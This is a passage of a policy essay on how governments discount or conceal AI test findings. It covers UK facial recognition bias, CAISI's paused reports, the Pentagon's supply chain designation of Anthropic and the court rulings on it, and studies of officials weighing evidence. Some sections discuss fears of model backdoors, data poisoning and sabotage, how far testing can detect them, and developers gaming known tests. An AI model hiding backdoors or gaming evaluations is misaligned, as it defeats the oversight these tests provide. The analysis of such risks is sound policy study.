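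The ministry has also bought a new algorithm, which its spokesperson said "has no statistically significant bias". The summary contains only the narrower claim that the algorithm can be used at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old algorithm also had a setting at which false matches did not vary significantly between groups, but police found it too restrictive. The bias could return if forces find that the new algorithm also produces too few leads at its fairest setting.

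The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. In a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that the ministry had received the first findings in March 2024 and that its ministers had known since October 2024. Police restored the lower threshold that same month.

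During that period, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). It is unclear whether the inspectors knew about the bias. The government later asked the same inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, so the inspectorate too had a past position to defend.

### Operational need and the people who bear the errors

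Operational need is a good reason to accept some errors. Police who followed up only near-certain leads would solve fewer crimes, and much of the harm would fall on victims. The Home Office's own tests found that a 2021 update to the software had produced seven times as many correct matches. Similarly, the Pentagon can argue that a supplier that can veto lawful missions is itself a danger, and that soldiers may need a useful tool before it is fully reliable.

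Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". It is unfair to call a lead that might identify a rapist a convenience, but Fussey's objection is stronger where police cannot say how many correct leads the lower threshold gives them.

Critics can also object that the people affected by the errors had no part in the decision. Police photograph people when they detain them, so the database includes some who were never convicted of anything, and a false match can make any of them a suspect. But the objection fails if it depends on their consent, because no police force could work that way. In a democracy, ministers may accept such risks on everyone's behalf.

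Ministers can claim that authority only if the public can hold them to account, but for more than a year Parliament and voters did not know there was anything to dispute. The ICO, whose job includes protecting the people in the database, could have asked for a count of correct leads or a trial of a middle threshold. Secrecy is easier to defend at the Pentagon, since publishing Grok's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them. Officials there can still show the findings and their own responses to members of Congress in private.

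On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies. A watchdog could reduce the conflict of interest if it could overrule the police on thresholds and received test results at the same time as police chiefs. Informal contact is unlikely to be enough, because the ICO had been in regular touch with the Home Office and the police throughout, but neither had told it about the bias.

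## Secret test results and limited court review

The public could argue about the British police threshold only after the Home Office had published the laboratory's results and journalists had obtained internal police documents. If a government keeps its test results and reasons secret, outsiders cannot show that an official discounted a safety finding, and an official who weighed the evidence properly cannot prove it. In 2026 the United States moved much of its testing of advanced models out of public view, and American courts can compare the evidence with the official explanation for only some of the resulting decisions.

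### CAISI loses its head, its lead role and its reports

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of CAISI, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. Fall resigned in July. The head of CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

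On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The classified tests cover only hacking, so they don't measure how useful a model would be for making biological weapons. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but doesn't mention CAISI. It creates no right enforceable in court.

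A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government, but outsiders could no longer see what findings decision-makers had received.

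The government suspended Fable days later. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before the suspension, and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. Officials may have discounted a reassuring finding from their own experts, agreed with an alarming one, or received a report too tentative to affect the decision. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

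Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already sued for the documents, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can order an agency to release records it wrongly withheld. But properly classified records are exempt, and the executive order classified the benchmarking process from the start.

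In November the Associated Press reported, in a story that ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to answer informally to one of its offices. Critics in the story fear that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The story relies on two unnamed former officials and gives no example of a changed finding, so it suggests that findings could be suppressed, but not that any have been. The new arrangement might help some findings reach decision-makers more directly, but before they wrote anything down, staff would also know which results their new supervisors would like.

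### What CAISI still publishes

CAISI still publishes some of its research, although the AP story describes it as having stopped. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. It also includes a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, conducted jointly with Britain's AISI, guidance on handling incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harm.

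The list includes no evaluation of an American model after the pause began. The most likely explanation is that officials stopped reports on American models, or at least on unreleased ones, but allowed reports on Chinese models and on methods. The exact terms of the instruction are not public, so officials may instead have approved exceptions one at a time.

Even the reports on Chinese models have narrowed. On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to complain, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer include results on censorship and Communist Party talking points (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that the administration's own AI plan tells CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for both.

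The public had been getting few reports even before the pause. The last pre-release test of an American model on NIST's list dates from before June 2025, when the center had a different name. But in 2026 the government began making decisions about American models, blocking two of Anthropic's and delaying one of OpenAI's. Test reports that would once have interested mainly researchers would now show what evidence officials had when they made such decisions.

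### Arguments over secrecy

According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could use a detailed report to decide which model to choose, what to use it for and which safeguard to attack. Secret tests are also harder to game, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers. Companies that voluntarily lend the government unreleased models might stop if it published the models' weaknesses.

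These are good reasons to withhold prompts, methods and unrepaired flaws, but weaker reasons to withhold a one-sentence conclusion. CAISI and AISI announced that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Anyone can download that model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The announcement was therefore at least as useful to attackers as a similar sentence would be about an American model that the developer could still repair. Officials might answer that American companies hand over their models on condition of confidentiality. That is a fair reason to treat those models differently, but it has more to do with preserving commercial cooperation than with security.

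Officials could also worry that publishing only harmless conclusions would reveal the harmful ones. Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and CAISI publishes reports on 90% of the sound models but only 30% of the flawed ones. A model without a report would then have a 64% chance of a serious flaw, and attackers would know which models to target. If CAISI published nothing, the chance would stay at 20%. This is a respectable argument for a blanket rule, but CAISI could avoid the problem just as well by publishing every conclusion after a fixed delay long enough for developers to make repairs.

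On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for a compromise. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he called the NSA's expertise critical and accepted that foreign governments might steal American models or poison their data. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible".

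The later reports on Chinese models give Budd part of what he wanted. His letter is mostly about research and competition with China, but publishing test results also helps with accountability. Even if scientists had learned nothing from a report on Fable, members of Congress could have compared it with the decision to suspend the model. Accountability requires that someone independent of the decision has both the right to see the findings and a duty to look at them, but it doesn't strictly require publication, because members of Congress could make the comparison in a closed session.

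### What American courts can compare

Courts usually make such comparisons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court explained this standard in *State Farm* (1983), a case about airbags and automatic seatbelts. A decision fails if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that "runs counter to the evidence before the agency", or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expert judgement.

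The part about contrary evidence comes closest to a rule against discounting. To apply it, judges read the *administrative record*, the file of material the agency had when it decided, and ask whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision on that file. They don't decide how much weight each finding deserved. So they can catch an agency that gave a strong safety finding no weight and offered no reason, but they are much less likely to catch one that gave the finding half its proper weight and wrote a plausible paragraph about its limits.

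An official can also make a decision first and write a faultless justification afterwards. Lawyers call this *pretext*, and the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for the census question in 2019 because of it. The rule against pretext has limits, because judges normally avoid inquiring into officials' motives, and a politically convenient decision can still be lawful if the stated reason is genuine.

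Both rules work only if there is an agency decision and somebody entitled to challenge it. A developer whose model the government blocks can usually meet those conditions. A person who fears a model that the government has left on sale usually can't, because no federal law requires approval before release and the company alone decided to launch. Suing an agency for failing to act is also hard. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. American courts are therefore more likely to hear claims that officials discounted a finding of safety than claims that they discounted a finding of danger.

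Even developers have little ability to challenge export controls in court. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. But in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a case brought by a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer, the federal appeals court in Washington required an extreme error for the statutory claim, and giving test results too little weight would be very unlikely to count as one.

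Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies this statute as the most likely basis for the June order against Fable and Mythos. The department regularly sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented, and suggests that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing the threat, the remedy and how likely other models are to have the same weakness.

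The exemption is sensible because export officials often act on secret intelligence, and if they had to defend each order in court first, a foreign army might get the goods before the order took effect. That reasoning applies better to a shipment of chips than to Fable, a model that was already public. The suspension also lasted more than two weeks, and the dispute was partly about a technical claim that officials could test on rival products. Even so, a judge is unlikely to decide whether the officials' explanation contradicted the test results.

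### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government did reach the courts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

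The first statute concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) compares the official explanation with the evidence in detail, which is missing from the Fable case.

The government had to give the court its administrative record, in which the whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a deployed model. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude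 model doesn't change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down.

Anthropic can supply a new model, and that would be an opportunity for sabotage. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The record contained no discussion of these tests, and no reason why they would fail to reveal hidden biases. This is the strongest sign of discounting in the case, because Michael described a danger and left out the department's own means of detecting it. (The account of the tests came from an Anthropic executive, who had an interest in the outcome, but the government's lawyers relied on his description too.)

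Leaving out the tests would have mattered little if they were bad at finding sabotage. Suppose Michael thought there was a 2% chance that Anthropic would poison its next model, and Hegseth would exclude any supplier whose chance exceeded 1%. If the tests catch 80% of poisoned models and sound models always pass, a pass lowers the chance to 0.4% and Anthropic is not excluded. If the tests catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to 1.6% and Anthropic is excluded. A reasoned memo would therefore have had to cover how well the tests work.

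The government addressed this point at a hearing on 30 July, when its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The argument is serious because a hidden backdoor may respond only to a trigger that no tester thinks to try. But the lawyers made it almost five months after the decision, and courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. The argument also applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for treating the company differently.

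Distrust can be evidence, because a company that objects to some military operations has more motive to interfere with them than one that doesn't. The breakdown of the relationship was also new information, so the government was entitled to rely less on its earlier checks, which included 18 months of vetting before it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. But Lin saw no basis for inferring from Anthropic's open refusal that it would secretly sabotage operations. Anthropic had stated its objections in negotiations and in public, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That behaviour suggests a future refusal would also be open.

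Lin also found signs of pretext:

- Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on Friday 27 February, and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday.
- Three days before the order, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
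- In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates.

The day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract. The email was outside the official record, but Lin admitted it because the record already contained evidence of bad faith. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and wrote that this conclusion didn't depend on the email.

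Hegseth announced the result before Michael wrote the assessment, so a more favourable assessment would probably not have changed the decision. Whether the opposite finding would have changed a decision is usually the hardest question for an outsider to answer, and nobody could have answered it here from the designation alone.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, argues that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a model.

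### A second court reaches the opposite result

Lin's ruling left the second designation in place. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael, a week after the ruling, insisting that Anthropic was still a designated risk. His statement was defensible, because the second designation rested on a separate procurement statute and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it.

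That court had been cautious from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. They also suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust were sufficient justification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

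On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's view that the designation had "ample support". The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

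The two rulings apply different statutes, so they don't formally contradict each other, but they show how much the outcome depends on what a judge accepts as evidence. Lin looked for facts that pointed to sabotage and found none. Katsas accepted a prediction about how Anthropic might behave, based on its conduct in the dispute.

A good argument for the majority's approach is that a military commander might reasonably refuse to accept even a 0.4% chance of sabotage in wartime, and that a judge has no expertise in setting that limit. But a low limit doesn't excuse an official from considering the tests. If a court accepts that a fear is reasonable without asking how the tests affect it, the official can discount the results completely and still win.

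### Reasons and alerts in the European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The European Commission must therefore give reasons when it restricts an AI model, and the company can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. These protections do not extend to a dispute like the Pentagon's, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

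EU courts have also considered how officials must justify rejecting expert advice. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, although its scientific committee had found no immediate risk to human health. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the court held that EU institutions may depart from a scientific opinion but must give specific reasons at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. It upheld the ban. Officials had cited evidence that antibiotic resistance could pass from animals to people, and the court accepted that they could act before the danger was proved.

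This standard demands more of officials who discount evidence than the American one does. An official can't reject an expert's finding by citing uncertainty in general terms, but can still make a precautionary decision that the expert would not have made.

The duty is much weaker when officials do nothing. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

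The Commission needs some of this freedom, because the panel could be wrong and the AI Office has few people to investigate. But if the Commission decides not to act, it normally adopts no legal act, so it doesn't have to state reasons and companies have no decision to challenge. Article 90 does not require it to publish a reply to the panel. The Commission could therefore leave an alert about a dangerous model without a public reply, while it would have to explain in detail any order to take the same model off the market. Requiring a written reply to each alert would remove much of this difference without obliging the Commission to agree with the panel. If a reply contained sensitive details, the Commission could publish it after a delay.

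## What studies of officials show about weighing evidence

If the European Commission had to reply to every alert, its letters would show how officials explained their decisions, but not whether the evidence had influenced those decisions. Experiments can measure that influence more directly, because researchers can randomly assign different findings to similar officials and compare their conclusions.

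Most of this research concerns other fields, such as development aid, city services and medicines. None of the studies described here asked officials to judge whether an AI system was dangerous. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) lists earlier work on how decision-makers use evidence. One of the listed studies gave 301 Pakistani deputy ministers training on AI and measured their support for AI in policy, not their response to a safety finding.

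### Good news and overconfidence

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies, either better or worse than they had expected, and assigned probabilities again.

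Vivalt and Coville measured each response with a number k:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate)

The value of k is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their earlier belief toward the evidence, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Under Bayes' rule, the right k depends on how precise the evidence is compared with the earlier belief. If the two are equally precise, k should be 0.5, so an official who expected a gain of 3 percentage points and saw evidence of 5 should move to 4. An official who treated the evidence as half as precise as it is would have a k of one third and move to about 3.7.

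People changed their views more when the news was good. In one version of the analysis, k was a statistically significant 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. When Vivalt and Coville counted only values between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Just over half of the responses fell in that range, so many people may have found the exercise confusing or reasoned in some other way. People also seemed to pay too little attention to a result's margin of error, though the evidence for this was often not statistically significant.

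The combined effect on beliefs was modest. In a simulation, the typical respondent who had seen six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while someone following Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. The respondent would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. An error of this size would change a regulator's decision only if the case was already close.

The policymakers' starting beliefs may matter more. They expected larger benefits than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Suppose the official who expected a gain of 3 points had a range of plausible values only half as wide as it should have been. The correct k for that belief is 0.2, so the official moves only to 3.4. That is a smaller change than half weight would have produced, so an observer could not tell this overconfidence from discounting, even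 though the official followed Bayes' rule exactly.

The study therefore supports the view that neglect of evidence depends on prior belief, and the problem could be worse with AI. Officials have little experience of advanced systems, so they should start with wide ranges for their estimates and revise them substantially in response to findings. The bias towards good news applies less reliably to AI, because what counts as good news depends on the official's job. An office that promotes AI will welcome a finding of safety, but an inspector who expects to be blamed for the next accident may respond more strongly to a finding of danger.

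The respondents did take uncertainty into account. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided real aid money between programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money. People also responded more sensibly to precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval, so a body that tests AI models might do well to state plainly how many attempts it made.

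### Political attitudes and simple arithmetic

In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. Some saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two invented schools, and had to say which school did better. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%, but the councillors had to work these out themselves. For some councillors the schools were called A and B, while for others one was public and the other private. A parallel experiment was about road maintenance.

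With neutral names, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their opinions on privatisation made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, those opinions mattered a great deal. Among councillors whose views fitted the figures best, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly. Among those whose views clashed with the figures most, only 38% to 61% did, when guessing would have given 50%. (The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.)

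In a third experiment, giving the councillors more evidence did not help. They saw one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. When the private supplier did better, the gap between the councillors who most favoured private suppliers and those who most favoured public ones grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, because the first group improved and the second changed little. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public supplier did better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

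The councillors only had to say which school did better according to the figures shown. A councillor who knows the local schools well may reasonably doubt a single table, but that doesn't excuse these answers. Many of the councillors misread the finding rather than discounting it.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong attitude can distort how people read even simple data, and a sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar pattern. The result applies best to ministers who see an AI test result briefly and already have a firm opinion of the company, and less well to an agency whose specialists spend weeks on a report and check each other's arithmetic. The councillors were mostly part-time politicians answering a survey about invented data, with nothing at stake.

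The neutral labels also suggest an easy precaution. A testing body could withhold the developer's name until officials had recorded what they thought a result meant. The officials who suspended Claude Fable 5 could have read the jailbreak report this way, although they would still have needed to know later whose safeguards they were relying on.

### Who paid for the research

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) examined distrust of a source in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*. They presented summaries of hypothetical trials of three invented drugs to 503 internists (specialists in adult medicine), of whom 269 took part. The trials' rigour varied at random, through features such as sample size, blinding and length of follow-up. The summaries also varied in what they disclosed about funding.

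The physicians had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But when a pharmaceutical company had paid for a trial, they considered it less rigorous, believed it less and were less willing to act on it, regardless of its quality. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

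The physicians were wrong to rate a trial's design lower because of who funded it, since funding doesn't change whether a trial is blinded. Their lower trust in the results is easier to defend, because a drug company, like an AI developer, may publish only its best results. Kesselheim and colleagues did not measure how much less the physicians should have trusted the results, so their study can't show whether the physicians went too far.

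Opinion at the time was divided. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, supported them, while Jeffrey Drazen's commentary in the same issue was titled "Believe the data". The effect may also be weaker elsewhere. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large impact on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions.

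If AI regulators behave like these internists, they will react to who produced a finding as well as to how good it is. That would affect much of the available evidence, because developers produce it, and might lead officials to trust a weak test too readily if a government laboratory ran it. However, unlike a physician reading a summary, some regulators can demand the unpublished results. Discounting all company evidence equally would be wrong when a developer reports that its own model is dangerous, because the developer had reason to play the problem down.

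### What American cities did with their own results

Officials who believe a finding may still do nothing about it. DellaVigna and colleagues followed up 73 randomised trials that a behavioural science team had run with 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested new letters and emails intended, for example, to get people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped to design the trials, the new wording cost little and the results came from the cities' own residents, so the cities were unusually well placed to use the evidence. Two to six years later, they were using the tested wording from 27% of the trials.

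The strength of the evidence made little difference to what cities adopted. They adopted 25% of the versions that had done worse than the comparison, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a positive and significant one. Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they already sent a similar message, and in 6 of 52 (12%) when the message was new. Academics and behavioural science staff had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but it was 55. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

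The four checks would give a misleading answer here. The opposite finding would apparently have changed few of these decisions, which usually suggests discounting. But most cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place, and they may have fully believed the result. In the researchers' survey about what would help them use successful wording, city employees rated priority from decision-makers highly and stronger evidence among the least useful, so doubt about the findings was evidently not the main obstacle.

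Evidence may also have influenced adoption more than the headline figures suggest. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. That difference could be due to chance, but a sample of 73 could easily be too small to detect a real one. DellaVigna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Brazilian mayors were more likely to adopt a tax reminder letter if they received trial evidence about it. Their reanalysis of the data suggests that the evidence had more influence in cities that were already sending a reminder.

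This study supports habit as the condition for acting on evidence. A regulator that already receives monthly safety reports on an AI system can respond to a bad result by changing the conditions for the following month, while one with no regular review has to create a procedure and find staff for it. The comparison probably works best for undramatic findings, such as a slightly higher error rate for one group of patients. It is much less useful for alarming findings, because a warning that reaches a minister can override routine within a day, as happened with Fable.

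### When the FDA departs from its advisers

The FDA offers a closer parallel, because it often asks outside experts to vote before it decides on a product, but even there research is limited. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) searched more than 10,000 records for empirical studies of influences on drug approvals other than clinical trial evidence and found 15. Ten of these mainly measured how quickly the FDA decided, which is a poor measure of whether it decided well.

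Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases, and three quarters of those departures were towards a stricter decision. This suggests a cautious agency. The breakdown that Brennan (2019) gives in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* suggests something else (the middle row follows by subtraction):

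| Committee's question | Meetings | FDA stricter | FDA more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new product | 271 | 48 | 8 |
| Approve a new use | 78 | 13 | 1 |
| Take a safety action, such as a warning or withdrawal | 27 | 1 | 12 |

In 73 of its 83 disagreements with its advisers, the FDA left things as they were, either by declining to approve something new or by declining to act against something already on sale. It disagreed with them about a fifth of the time on new products, but almost half the time on safety actions. Reluctance to change would explain both kinds of refusal, whereas caution about danger would explain only the refusals to approve new products.

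Some of this reluctance was only delay. Zhang and colleagues counted the FDA as disagreeing on a safety action if it had not acted within a year. Of the 48 new products that the agency held back, 29 later won approval. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021 and followed the decisions until November 2022. By then the FDA had acted in line with 88% of the votes that could be classified, including 23 of 26 on safety actions.

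Over this longer period, by contrast, most of the disagreements on new drugs were cases where the FDA approved a drug against a committee's vote. The FDA approved 20 of the 60 drugs that a committee had voted against, and failed to approve only 5 of the 147 that a committee had supported. Many of the 20 approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available, but the agency usually didn't ask the committee to look at it.

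None of these disagreements proves that the FDA discounted the advice, since its staff may know things the committee doesn't. The agency departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided, as one would expect if it gave split votes less weight. Agreement doesn't prove that the advice had any influence either, because the experts may simply have predicted what the FDA would do. Forrest and colleagues identified only one study designed to estimate the influence of votes, and it found that a larger majority for approval made approval more likely.

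The finding most relevant to AI is that officials respond slowly to warnings about products already in use. A regulator may need stronger evidence to restrict a system it has approved than it would have needed to refuse it, whether from habit or because withdrawal disrupts users. The parallel with drugs could fail because a developer can change or switch off a model within hours, while a drug warning takes longer to reach doctors. The parallel also depends on having advice to compare with the regulator's decision. FDA committees normally see the data and vote in public, whereas Utah's medical board had no test data when it objected to AI prescription renewals. Even the FDA now seeks such advice less often, holding 18 drug committee meetings in 2021 compared with 50 in 2012.

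### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning on the label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others for comparison. That July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, including four or five missing warnings, but said the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected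 figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If five of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, so a few errors in the records could account for most of the difference.

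A more basic objection is that difficult applications take longer. Reviewers are more likely to still be working on a drug with worrying data when the deadline approaches, and that drug may turn out to be dangerous however carefully they decide. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the study omitted obvious alternative explanations and still contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, whose reputation was at stake, but anyone with the data can check the objection.

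*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Cohen, Gurun and Li, provides better evidence that haste itself does harm. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these periods had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. This evidence is better because there is no obvious reason why difficult applications would be ready in December, although companies might time their submissions to suit the calendar.

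These studies support the claim that haste leads to worse decisions, but not the more specific claim that it leads officials to discount evidence. A hurried reviewer may read a warning and give it too little weight, or may never read it. The studies also cover only approvals, whereas with Fable, haste led to a restriction. A drug that officials wrongly reject in a hurry never reaches patients and has no safety record, so the data can't show whether haste favours approval or produces more errors of every kind.

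AI testers can have much less time than drug reviewers. The FDA aims to decide most applications within 10 months, while the voluntary American process for testing AI models lasts at most 30 days. The comparison is imperfect because the AI process doesn't end in an approval, so officials feel less pressure to declare the model safe. Where approval is required, an agency could make the effect of deadlines measurable by recording when each test result arrived, when it made its decision and how much time remained before the deadline.

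## How discounting weakens later checks on deployment

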